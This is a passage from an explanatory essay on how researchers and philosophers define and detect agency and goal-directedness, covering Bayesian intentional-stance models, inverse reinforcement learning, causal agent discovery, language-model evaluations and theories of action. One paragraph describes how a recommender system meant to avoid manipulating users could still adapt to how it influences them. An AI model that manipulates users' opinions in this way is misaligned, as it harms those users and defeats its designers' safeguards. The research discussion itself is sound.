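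The observer doesn't know which device or which goal to consider, so the calculation averages over many of each. If x is the series of inputs and y the series of outputs, the two averages, or mixtures, are:

M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d · d(y | x), summed over the devices d

M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u · π_u(y | x), summed over the goals u

Here d(y | x) is the probability that device d would produce these outputs, and π_u(y | x) is the probability that an agent with goal u would. The weights w_d add up to 1, as do the weights w_u, and they express how plausible the observer finds each device or goal beforehand. If the observer starts with even odds between agent and device, Bayes' rule gives:

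P(agent | y, x) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Orseau and colleagues informally discuss three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas saying that the stone "wants" to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when it is cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. For the third example, a game-playing computer, they use the Go program AlphaGo. One of its neural networks can play well by reacting to the board without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of numbers, but its goal is just to win at Go. So even a purely reactive system can be a clear case for the intentional stance.

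### A worked example

Orseau and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. A triangle moves one square at a time in any of four directions.

A device here reacts to two things, its last move and what is in the square ahead of it. There are four possible last moves and six kinds of square, which makes 24 situations. If n is the number of times the triangle has been in a situation, and n_up, n_down, n_left and n_right count the moves it made there, the device mixture is the product, over all the situations, of

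3! · n_up! · n_down! · n_left! · n_right! / (n + 3)!

An agent has the goal of reaching one of the balloons, and each balloon has a weight of ¼. The agent makes one of the best moves for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The observer doesn't know ε and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Suppose the triangle has made T moves, of which k were best moves for goal u, and let b be the number of equally good best moves at a given step. Then π_u is the product of three factors:

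- 1/b for each best move the triangle made
- 1/(4 − b) for each other move it made
- 1 / ((T + 1) · C(T, k)), where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from T

Now suppose the triangle moves up eight times, and each time it has open space ahead and its previous move was "up". Its situation is the same every time, so M_d is 3! · 8! / 11! = 1/165. We can get the same number by multiplying the probabilities that the device mixture gives each move, which are 1/4 for the first "up", 2/5 for the second, 3/6 for the third, and so on to 8/11 for the eighth.

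If one balloon is straight ahead, "up" is the only best move towards it at every step, and π_u for that balloon is 1/9. Its weight is ¼, so it contributes 1/36 to M_g. The other balloons can only add to this, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is at least (1/36) / (1/36 + 1/165), or 0.82.

If all four balloons are directly behind the triangle, every move is wrong. Each π_u is then (1/3)⁸ · 1/9 = 1/59,049, and so is M_g. The probability of agency falls to about 0.003.

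The triangle moved exactly the same way in both cases. The results differ because the observer considered only four goals, and in the second case none of them explained the movement. If we add reaching the top wall as a fifth goal and give all five equal weight, the 0.003 becomes 0.79.

The result also depends on the calculation's assumptions about how agents behave. Suppose all four balloons are far away, up and to the right, so that "up" and "right" are always equally good. Eight moves up then give a probability of only 0.07, because the model's agents choose at random between equally good moves and would probably have gone right at some point. But a person crossing a field to the far corner might easily walk along one side first.

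### What the experiments found

In the experiments, Orseau and colleagues chose the triangle's path themselves and calculated how well each mixture predicted it. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each likelihood, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| Path | Device | Agent | Probability of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Almost 0 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Almost 0 |
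| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 0.999 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Almost 1 |
| Towards the magenta balloon, then to the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 | Almost 1 |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

A system that takes a slow route to the blue balloon still looks like an agent, because the balloon is hard to reach and a system that simply reacted to walls would be unlikely to get there.

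For the path that changes direction, Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to switch goals with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, so switches become less likely over time. Without these switches, the agent's score is 92.1, much worse than the device's 64.5, and the triangle would count as a device. Switching has to be limited because an observer who lets an agent change its goal at every step can explain any path.

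The random path has a 0.92 probability of coming from a device, but this is not good evidence that it did. The calculation assumes that the triangle must be either an agent or a device, so the 0.92 only shows that a device explains the path better than an agent does. Both explain it poorly, since giving every move a probability of ¼ would score 138.6, which is better than either mixture.

Orseau and colleagues also considered an observer who allows every device that a computer program can describe, but gives longer programs less weight. One such program could work out what an agent with a given goal would do and then do it. So the device description would never need to be more than a fixed amount longer than the agent description.

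To avoid this, they suggested also penalising programs that take a long time to run. But agent descriptions aren't penalised for the time spent planning, so everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they proposed a heavier penalty on complicated goals. The result therefore depends partly on how the observer counts the computation used for planning.

### Too many goals fit the same behaviour

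The grid-world observer had only four goals to consider, but without such a limit there are always too many. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers try to infer the reward function (a score for each state or action) behind observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions make a given behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is always one of them, because it makes every behaviour equally good, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains.

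Researchers can exclude this answer by adding requirements, for example that the observed behaviour must do much better than the alternatives under the reward function. If the agent is perfectly rational, they can also narrow down its goals by watching it in many different environments.

However, people and most machines are not perfectly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer who sees the behaviour π has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

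For every reward function there is some planner that produces the observed behaviour. Suppose a predator in the pursuit problem always moves towards the prey. Here are four explanations:

- It wants to catch the prey and chooses its moves well.
- It wants to get away from the prey and always chooses the worst possible move.
- It wants nothing, and its planner produces these moves whatever it wants.
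- It wants only to make these particular moves, and it does what it wants.

More observations won't help, since all four explanations predict every move the predator makes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Applying a pair's planner to its reward produces the behaviour, so no pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The last two explanations add almost nothing to a description of the behaviour, so they are about as simple as possible.

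A sensible account of a person, with recognisable goals and biases, is more complicated than the simplest accounts that fit the person's behaviour. It is also about as simple as an account in which the person has the opposite goals and acts against them. Armstrong and Mindermann call these results semi-formal because simplicity here is measured by program length, which depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that makes the sensible account very short.

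McCarthy had been more optimistic. He compared ascribing beliefs to solving a cryptogram, which almost never has two different solutions unless the message is very short. He expected the same of beliefs, because otherwise we would often be unable to decide what our acquaintances believe.

Armstrong and Mindermann think people usually agree about one another because we share assumptions about what people want and how they make mistakes, and that nobody could derive these assumptions from behaviour alone. If so, McCarthy may be right that there is usually one good ascription, but only for observers who already share such assumptions. Orseau and colleagues make assumptions of this kind when they choose four goals and a particular model of how agents make mistakes.

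In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) found that every system can be described in terms of goals and beliefs, so having such a description doesn't set any class of systems apart. In their framework, an observer describes a system by imagining an environment that the system believes it is in and an event that counts as success. The description fits if no other behaviour by the system would make success more likely. It may be trivial, in that success doesn't depend on what the system does.

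Every deterministic system, and no other kind, has a description that only its behaviour fits. Even deterministic systems usually have other descriptions. McGregor and colleagues consider it a strength of their framework that it allows several descriptions of one system, because an observer who takes the intentional stance also has to choose how to apply it.

### Short behaviours and lucky accidents

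Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, make two objections to the approach of Orseau and colleagues. One is that the approach reveals little about a system with very few possible behaviours, such as one that makes a single choice between two options. Any description of that choice is already so short that mentioning a goal can't shorten it.

The grid world has a similar problem. Suppose the triangle has moved up only once, and each balloon is either straight ahead of it or straight behind. The probability that the triangle is an agent is then 0.67 if all four balloons are ahead and 0.40 if all four are behind. If one is ahead and three are behind, the probability is exactly 0.50, the same as the observer's starting probability.

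Kenton and colleagues also object that the approach looks only at what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe behaves optimally for stopping the water, but it isn't trying to stop anything.

This rock may not trouble Orseau and colleagues much, because they would also consider the device description, and "stay still" is about as short as a description can be. But more complicated accidents would mislead them. A toy that played back a recorded list of moves could happen to take a winding route to a balloon and get the same score as a robot that had steered there. The triangle had no goal, since the experimenters chose all its moves. Kenton and colleagues would instead ask whether a system would have behaved differently if its actions had had different effects.

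### Requiring consistent beliefs

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, use what happens inside the system as well as its outputs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which the agent has to act without seeing the full state of the world. Their test assumes that we know all the system's internal states and how they change. It has two parts:

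- Each internal state must correspond to a belief, in the form of a probability for each possible state of the world. When the system receives an input, its next internal state must correspond to the belief that Bayes' rule gives for that input.
- The system's actions must be the best ones for its goal, given those beliefs.

For example, a machine might listen for an animal hiding in one of two bushes and then point at a bush. Each rustle comes from the animal's bush with probability ¾ and from the other bush with probability ¼. The machine keeps a count, which goes up by one for a rustle on the left and down by one for a rustle on the right. It points left when the count is above zero and right otherwise.

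We can interpret a count of 1 as odds of 3 to 1 that the animal is on the left, a count of 2 as 9 to 1, and so on. Each rustle on the left then triples the odds, as Bayes' rule requires. Pointing to the likelier bush is also the best action if the goal is to point at the animal, so the machine passes the test.

Now suppose the count can't go above 2. After two rustles on the left, a third should raise the odds from 9:1 to 27:1, but the count stays at 2. The interpretation is no longer consistent, even though the machine would point the same way for now. Biehl and Virgo accept that their test leaves out systems whose reasoning is only approximately right. This is a serious limitation because it probably rules out interpreting most real animals and machines this way.

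The beliefs have to be consistent but needn't be true. If someone puts the machine where rustles come from either bush at random, it will still pass the test, though its conclusions will be worthless. In Rosenschein and Kaelbling's account, by contrast, a machine can't carry false information.

The test makes it harder to invent beliefs for a system, because each change of internal state has to fit them. However, it still allows too many goals. If we interpret the machine as having a reward of zero everywhere, all its actions are optimal, so the second part of the test excludes nothing.

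### Measuring goal-directedness

Some researchers now measure how strongly a system's behaviour points to a goal, instead of deciding whether it is an agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better a goal predicts the system's actions than chance does. For each level of competence an agent with the goal might have, the method takes the most random behaviour that does that well. It then keeps whichever of these behaviours best predicts the system's actions. The score is the average log-probability that this behaviour gives those actions, minus the average under uniformly random guessing.

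In their example, a mouse can go left or right and smells which way the cheese is. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives an average log-probability of −0.50. A coin toss gives −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options. A mouse that always goes away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because knowing where the cheese is makes its behaviour just as predictable.

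A thermostat that always makes the right choice would also get the highest possible score, although Orseau and colleagues consider it a borderline case. MacDermott and colleagues compare predictions based on the goal only with chance, so the score doesn't fall if a simple mechanical rule predicts the thermostat equally well.

MacDermott and colleagues also tested their measure in a grid world where the agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. When they made the goal larger, and so easier to reach, the best policy's score also fell, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

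The score depends heavily on what the goal can be about. Any system that isn't random gets the highest score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, as in the fourth explanation of the predator. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals that concern something other than the agent's own behaviour, such as where it ends up. They note that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would therefore tell us little.

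Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. A mouse heading for a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. We could swap the cheese for other food and see what the mouse does, but we could always describe its goal in more detail.

They also point out that goals are harder to infer in multiagent systems. A mouse that walks away from the cheese while another watches may be bluffing, or it may just have a poor sense of smell. To work out each mouse's goal, we need to know what it thinks the other is doing, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

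A system may also fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) try to distinguish this from a lack of goal-directedness. They estimate a model's abilities, work out how well it could do on a larger task if it used them fully, and compare that with its actual performance. They tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and most did worse than their abilities allowed.

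Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural evidence with evidence from inside the system. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal square in a series of grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid did not significantly change the model's performance. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it picked up the key and reached the goal every time.

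They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. We can't tell from its moves alone whether it had some slight desire for keys or wanted only to reach the goal and wrongly expected the key to help.

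Arghal and colleagues also trained other programs to read the model's internal activity. These programs recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions the model represented for itself and the goal, and the model's moves mostly fitted this map. The map makes it easier to tell a mistake from a different goal, because a move away from the real goal square may be a good move towards the position the model represents for the goal. The useless key is harder to explain this way. A model that represents the key's position correctly could still go there either because reaching the key is one of its goals or because it misrepresents what the key does.

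## Agents as systems that adapt to the effects of their actions

A toy that replays recorded moves and a robot that steers might both reach a balloon. If we rewired their wheels so that turning left took them right, the robot could work out new moves, while the toy would keep replaying the old ones.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues use this difference to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They adapt the definition from Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons. For example, a firm sets the price it expects to bring in the most profit. If it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably set a different one.

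### The mouse and the cheese

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

A causal graph has a variable for each thing that can vary, and an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another. Here the mouse's choice affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese:

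choice → position → cheese

Researchers can find the arrows by intervening, which means setting a variable themselves and seeing what else changes. Moving a barometer's needle by hand doesn't change the weather, so no arrow runs from the needle to the weather, even though the two usually change together.

The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are:

- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
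- going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

So the mouse should go right. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that learns of the change should go left. The figures also swap if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that three times out of four the mouse ends up on the side it didn't head for. The mouse should then head left, because that makes it more likely to end up on the right.

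Kenton and colleagues represent such changes by adding a node for the mechanism behind each variable. The mouse's policy is the mechanism behind its choice, the iciness of the floor is the mechanism behind its position, and the probabilities of the cheese being in each place are the mechanism behind whether the mouse gets it. Arrows can also run between mechanisms. An arrow from iciness to policy means that changing how icy the floor is changes how the mouse chooses.

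The mouse can adapt only to a change it can find out about. One way to let it find out is to put it in the same grid many times. If the experimenter changes a mechanism, for example by making the floor more slippery in every round, the mouse can learn this and adapt. If the experimenter puts the mouse on the left in a single round, only its position in that round changes, and it has no chance to adapt.

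### Finding decisions and goals by experiment

Kenton and colleagues' algorithms work out from experiments which variables are decisions and which are goals, without assuming in advance that the mouse is an agent. In the mouse's case, the steps are:

1. Take each pair of variables, including the mechanisms. Change one, hold everything else fixed, and draw an arrow if the other responds. This gives arrows to the mouse's policy from the iciness and from the cheese's location.
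2. Test whether the mouse cares about a variable for its own sake. Arrange things so that the mouse has the same chance of getting the cheese wherever it ends up. It then has no reason to respond to the ice, so its position was only a means to something else. Getting the cheese leads to nothing further in the graph, so it passes this test automatically.
3. Test whether the mouse responds because of what its choice leads to. Let a coin toss determine where the mouse ends up, whatever it chooses. It then has no reason to change its policy when the cheese moves.
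4. Keep the arrows that pass both tests. The variable whose mechanism such an arrow points to is a decision, and the variable whose mechanism it comes from is a goal. Decisions and goals that these arrows connect belong to the same agent.

The third step excludes a mouse that drifts towards the smell of cheese regardless of where it ends up. Such a mouse would change direction when the cheese moved, even if a coin toss determined its final position, so the algorithms would not count its movement as a decision.

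Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithms find the right decisions, goals and agents under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions lead to its own goals, and no two agents share a goal.
- Every agent learns of each change and responds in the best possible way.
- When two policies are equally good, an agent always picks the same one.
- Only decisions have mechanisms that respond for the sake of their consequences.
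- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way.

The last assumption lets the experimenter make a goal depend entirely on a decision. For the mouse, this means removing the ice and always putting the cheese on the right, so the mouse goes right. The experimenter then always puts the cheese on the left, and the mouse has to switch if its goal is to get the cheese. Smaller changes might reveal nothing. If the mouse's probability of ending up on the side it chose rose from 0.75 to 0.9, it would still do best to go right.

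The first assumption is restrictive because it leads the algorithms to wrongly treat a robot and a person with the same goal as one agent. The algorithms would presumably make the same mistake with four predators that each decide for themselves but share the goal of capturing the prey. Stone and Veloso count these predators as four agents.

Some goals, such as a reward of zero everywhere, fit any behaviour, so *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) calls an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings. But a mouse that wanted to avoid the cheese would also switch sides when the cheese moved. The algorithms show that the mouse's choice depends on the cheese, but we can conclude that it wants the cheese only if we assume that it chooses well.

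### Systems and the processes that made them

The table applies the definition to five systems. Kenton and colleagues discuss the rock, the thermostat and the learned policy, and the verdicts on the other two follow from the same reasoning.

| System | Change in the effects of its actions | Does it adapt by itself? | Does it adapt together with the process that made it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock that happens to block a pipe | Someone widens the pipe | No | No, since nobody chose the rock |
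| Thermostat | The heater now cools the room | No | Yes, its designers would wire it differently |
| Ordinary payroll program | The bank starts reading dollars as cents | No | Yes, its programmers would change the output |
| Simple grid-world predator | Its left and right moves swap | No | Yes, its designers would change its rule |
| Learned policy, frozen after training | The rules of its game change | Generally no | Yes, training would produce a different policy |

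If its heater becomes weaker, a thermostat leaves it on for longer, but it still follows the same rule of heating whenever the room is too cold. If the heater starts cooling the room, the thermostat needs a new rule and has no way to find one. A thermostat that tried both settings and kept whichever brought the room closer to the target would pass by itself. Haynes and Sen's predators come closer to passing than the simple predator does, because they learned from collisions to try other moves.

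Including the creation process makes the test much easier to pass. If a plumber had cut the rock to fit the pipe, the plumber and the rock together would count as an agent. So would a chair and its designer. This shows that someone made the chair for a purpose, but not whether the chair itself is an agent. Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, wrote in a discussion below their online summary of the paper that a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers, and a spinal reflex from evolution. He contrasted these with "proper agents", such as people, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

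The distinction matters most for machine learning. During training, a reinforcement learning program tries out actions and adjusts its policy to get more reward, so it adapts to the effects of its actions. Once training ends and the policy no longer changes, the policy by itself is generally not an agent, though it may still be very capable. Orseau and colleagues regard a Go-playing network as a clear case for the intentional stance, even if it only reacts to the board. By the causal definition, it isn't an agent, because it would keep playing the same way if the rules changed. Both verdicts are useful, because the goal of winning at Go predicts the network's moves, but only as long as the rules stay the same.

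Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on how long we give it to adapt. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues compare a person who puts on a coat in cold weather with a species that evolves warmer fur. They use Dennett's distinction between agents that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. They think language models probably belong in the last group, because people can teach them some things in a prompt.

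Kenton and colleagues also use their method to check arguments about safety. One proposal for preventing a recommender system from manipulating its users was to have it maximise the clicks predicted by a model of their original opinions, so that it would seem to gain nothing from changing those opinions. But developers often build such a model from data on users' past clicks. If recommendations started to influence users differently, the data would change, then the model, and then the recommendations. The system would therefore be adapting to how it influences people, which the proposal was supposed to prevent.

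### A language model that learns of a change

Suppose a coding agent is trying to free up disk space, and the user mentions that the delete command now moves files to an archive folder on the same disk. A good agent would find another way to free up space. Its behaviour changes because the effects of its actions have changed, even though the language model's parameters stay the same.

The coding agent's policy has changed if "policy" means how it uses its tools after the user's remark. If a policy instead covers every possible conversation, the remark is just another input, and the policy is as fixed as the Go network's. But by that standard people might not be agents either, since we could describe a person as following one fixed rule that takes in everything they have ever experienced. The thermostat's policy doesn't change under either definition, because it has no way to take in the information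 about the heater.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) fits the second reading. It defines an agent as a map from changes in the environment to policies, so the map can stay fixed while the policies differ. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) makes a similar distinction between executing a policy and generating one. Its example of executing a policy is a program that manages a group of computers by following corrective steps a developer wrote in advance. A language-model agent instead generates a policy, working out its steps after it receives a goal. The paper treats the distinction as a matter of degree, with ordinary planning programs somewhere in between.

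Frozen parameters therefore don't rule out adaptation, and experiments can measure how much a model adapts. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on command-line tasks. They changed something that a successful attempt had relied on, such as how a command worked, but kept the goal the same and the task possible. On one set of 140 tasks, the average success rate fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. When the instructions mentioned the change without saying what to do about it, the models recovered an average of 71.7% of the lost performance.

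In one task, the models had to start a server, but the command they usually used to keep it running in the background no longer worked. In one attempt, GPT-5.4-mini read the error log, started the server without that command and finished the task. In another, it kept retrying the blocked command and failed. The same frozen model can therefore adapt in one attempt and not in another, which makes it hard to classify under a yes-or-no definition.

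Models that noticed a change did not always revise their strategy. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised a change in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. An experimenter who saw only that a model failed couldn't tell whether it had missed the change or couldn't work out how to respond.

A change in behaviour can also be mistaken for adaptation. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) cites evidence that the wording of a tool's description strongly affects how models use the tool, even when the tool does the same thing. A model that is only sensitive to wording might therefore seem to adapt when a user describes a new effect. A fair test should also include changes of wording that leave the effects the same, and a good agent shouldn't respond to them.

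### Choosing variables and intervening

Someone must choose the variables before running the algorithms, and this choice affects which variables are identified as decisions and goals. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer whose blueprint is used to build a thermometer that gives correct readings. If the graph includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the correctness of the readings, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the goal. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out correctness instead makes the thermometer the goal.

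The number of agents can also change with the graph's level of detail. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an "actor" chooses the action with the highest prediction. The algorithms find two agents, a critic whose goal is accurate predictions and an actor whose goal is high predictions. Neither has reward itself as its goal. But a simpler graph, with only the action, its result and the reward, has one agent, whose goal is reward. Jørgensen and colleagues show that the simpler graph is a valid summary of the detailed one, which explains why the whole system pursues a goal that neither part has.

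The 2022 abstract describes an algorithm for discovering agents from data. The abstract of the 2023 journal version, reprinted in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), adds the words "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

Someone also has to decide which variables are mechanisms. Ryan Carey, commenting on the online summary, asked what counts as a policy in a physical system and doubted that there was an objective answer. Everitt replied that repeating the same situation many times gives a natural division, because whatever stays in place from one round to the next belongs to the mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues still found the division arbitrary in their paper on measuring goal-directedness. They describe a causal model that can be written with or without mechanism variables. The algorithms find an agent only in the version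 with mechanism variables, although both versions describe essentially the same thing.

The other main limit is the need to intervene. An experimenter can easily move a mouse's cheese, but nobody can change how an economy responds to interest rates while holding everything else fixed, to see whether a central bank adapts. Software is much easier to experiment on, but the number of experiments can still become very large. To rule out an arrow between two variables, the algorithm as written has to try every combination of values for all the others. With 20 variables that have two values each, that is 2¹⁸, or 262,144 combinations for a single pair. Kenton suggested in the same discussion that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, but that is roughly the number of pairs and leaves out these combinations.

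Everitt thought the algorithms' main value was in clarifying concepts, so it hardly mattered whether they were practical. This seems fair for the thermostat, because we already know how it works and can answer the question without doing the experiment. That view is less helpful for a new AI system whose response to a change nobody can predict.

### Functional agency

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, turned the causal definition into a working definition for AI systems. They call it functional agency, and it has three conditions, which overlap with Stone and Veloso's ingredients:

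| Condition | What the system must be able to do | Closest ingredient in Stone and Veloso |
|---|---|---|
| Action generation | Use information from its environment to produce actions that serve an objective | Actions and goals |
| Outcome model | Represent how actions relate to outcomes | Part of domain knowledge |
| Adaptation | Change its behaviour when that relation changes, and still do at least as well | None |

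Stone and Veloso's domain knowledge is broader than an outcome model, since it can include facts that don't describe the effects of actions, such as staff records. Kenton and colleagues require only that the system adapts, whatever it represents. The two requirements may be close in practice, since Richens and Everitt proved that one can recover a causal model from the decisions of an agent that copes well enough with changes.

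Miehling and colleagues treat functional agency as a matter of degree. They exclude the thermostat because it has no model of the outcomes of its actions and can't adapt. They rate a self-driving car higher, since it can predict how steering and braking will change its position and speed. A language model can adapt to what it reads in a conversation, but they think it has learned only which responses tend to go with which prompts. That rating seems too low for a coding agent, which can run a command and see what happens. Miehling and colleagues would probably agree, because they argue that tools and feedback can give a whole system more functional agency than its language model has.

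Under their definition, a system qualifies as an agent even if a person supplies all its goals, as long as it adapts how it pursues them. The causal definition doesn't depend on where goals come from either. The algorithms can show that a mouse's choice depends on getting the cheese, and the result is the same whether the mouse evolved to want cheese or an engineer built it to.

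## When actions and goals are the system's own

Stone and Veloso's definition requires an agent to have goals and actions but doesn't explain what makes either of them the agent's own. Some philosophers and biologists think it matters a great deal whether a mouse evolved to want cheese or was built by an engineer to want it. Whether the mouse acts at all is a separate question, since it could run to the cheese or merely slide there on the ice.

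### One action, several descriptions

Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over if we subtract the fact that a person's arm goes up from the fact that the person raises it. The most influential modern answer is Donald Davidson's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* explains. On this view, the person has a desire and a belief that together make sense of the movement and also cause it. For example, Larry may want both a haircut and a cream soda, and believe he can get both from Gus the barber. Either reason would make sense of a trip to Gus, but if only the haircut made him go, only the haircut explains the trip. Davidson concluded that the reason for an action must also be its cause.

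Davidson's best-known example is a man who flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man didn't alert the prowler intentionally, but it is still something he did, because it is the same event as flipping the switch, which he did intentionally. An event is an action if it is intentional under some description.

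Suppose instead that the man trips over the edge of the carpet and hits the switch with his shoulder. He doesn't seem to have acted. But Hist-Analytic's *Anscombe's Critique of Chisholm's Theory of Agency* reports that Elizabeth Anscombe feared Davidson's test might make even tripping over a carpet an action. The man was crossing the room on purpose, and the trip was part of how he crossed it.

The same difficulty in describing actions arises in the pursuit problem. A predator that moves up one square may also be getting closer to the prey and blocking a teammate. Stone and Veloso don't have to decide which of these is its action, because the rules of the game list five possible moves, which include "up" but not "block a teammate".

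Outside a game, there is usually no such list of actions. Wooldridge and Jennings, in *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, an earlier version of their survey, thought this made action a poor basis for defining agents. They borrowed the philosopher John Searle's example of Gavrilo Princip, and the question of whether his action in 1914 was pulling a trigger, firing a gun, killing Archduke Ferdinand or starting the First World War. Davidson could accept all four as descriptions of one event.

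Wooldridge and Jennings also worried about an infinite regress. Someone waves by lifting an arm, muscles lift the arm, neurons make the muscles contract, and so on. To stop the regress, we need some basic kind of action, an idea they considered suspect. Davidson stopped at bodily movement, because he thought that all we ever do is move our bodies, and "the rest is up to nature". This is a natural place to stop for people, but it doesn't work for a payroll program, which has no body.

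### The climber and the rope

Davidson also found a serious problem for his own view. In his example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows he could do this by loosening his hold. The thought unnerves him so much that his hold loosens. His desire and belief make sense of the movement and cause it, but he didn't let go intentionally.

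Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, because the right mental states cause the movement in the wrong way. In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man fired intentionally and got the result he wanted, but it seems wrong to say he killed his enemy intentionally.

One proposed solution requires the movement to respond to the circumstances. A climber who let go on purpose would move his hands differently if the rope were sticky, and might not let go at all if he noticed that a safety latch still attached the rope to him. The unnerved climber's hands would loosen the same way in either case. Davidson doubted that anyone could fully analyse action in terms of its mental causes.

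Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1978 that a movement is an action if it is under the person's guidance while it happens, regardless of what came before it. Di Nucci (2013) defends this approach in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, arguing that the climber and the pigs are convincing counterexamples because both involve a lack of control.

Guidance doesn't require constant intervention. Frankfurt describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is happy with its speed and direction, so does nothing. The driver is still guiding the car, because he is ready and able to intervene. The climber isn't guiding his hands in this way.

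Frankfurt's account also covers spiders. A spider is active when it walks across a table, but not when the wind blows it across. According to *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, Frankfurt thought this was the same contrast that we find in people, so we can't explain it by mental abilities that spiders lack. Davidson's view excludes spiders. He held that only a creature with the concept of belief can have beliefs, and concluded that animals can't act for reasons. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) objects that such accounts take human agency as the model for all agency and so exclude most animals as well as AI systems.

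However, Frankfurt's account distinguishes an agent's actions from its other movements, and assumes we have already identified the agent. Carter discusses Frankfurt's example of a person's pupils, which widen as the light fades. This movement is purposive, because it adjusts to changes that would otherwise interfere with it, but it isn't an action, because a mechanism guides it and the person doesn't. A thermostat is also a mechanism that makes adjustments, for example by keeping the heater on for longer when someone opens a window. Frankfurt's account doesn't tell us whether the thermostat guides the heater as an agent or is like the mechanism in the eye, with no agent behind it.

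Wooldridge and Jennings considered defining an agent, without reference to mental states, as anything that performs "autonomous rational action". "Autonomous" here means acting without direct intervention, and "rational" means doing as well as possible on some measure of performance. They warned that this definition would admit even a transistor, a simple electronic switch. If the measure is whether it passes current exactly when its control signal is on, a working transistor gets a perfect score. But we chose that measure, and a low score is neither good nor bad for the transistor.

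### Norms that come from staying in existence

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), tried to explain when a measure of success belongs to the system itself. They began with the common idea that an agent does something by itself, in an environment, according to certain goals or norms. From this they derived three conditions:

- Individuality: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer don't do this. They form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them together.
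- Interactional asymmetry: the system is a source of activity and doesn't only undergo what happens to it.
- Normativity: the system regulates this activity by norms that arise from its own organisation, so it can succeed or fail by its own standard. A planet, by contrast, can't fail to follow the laws of nature.

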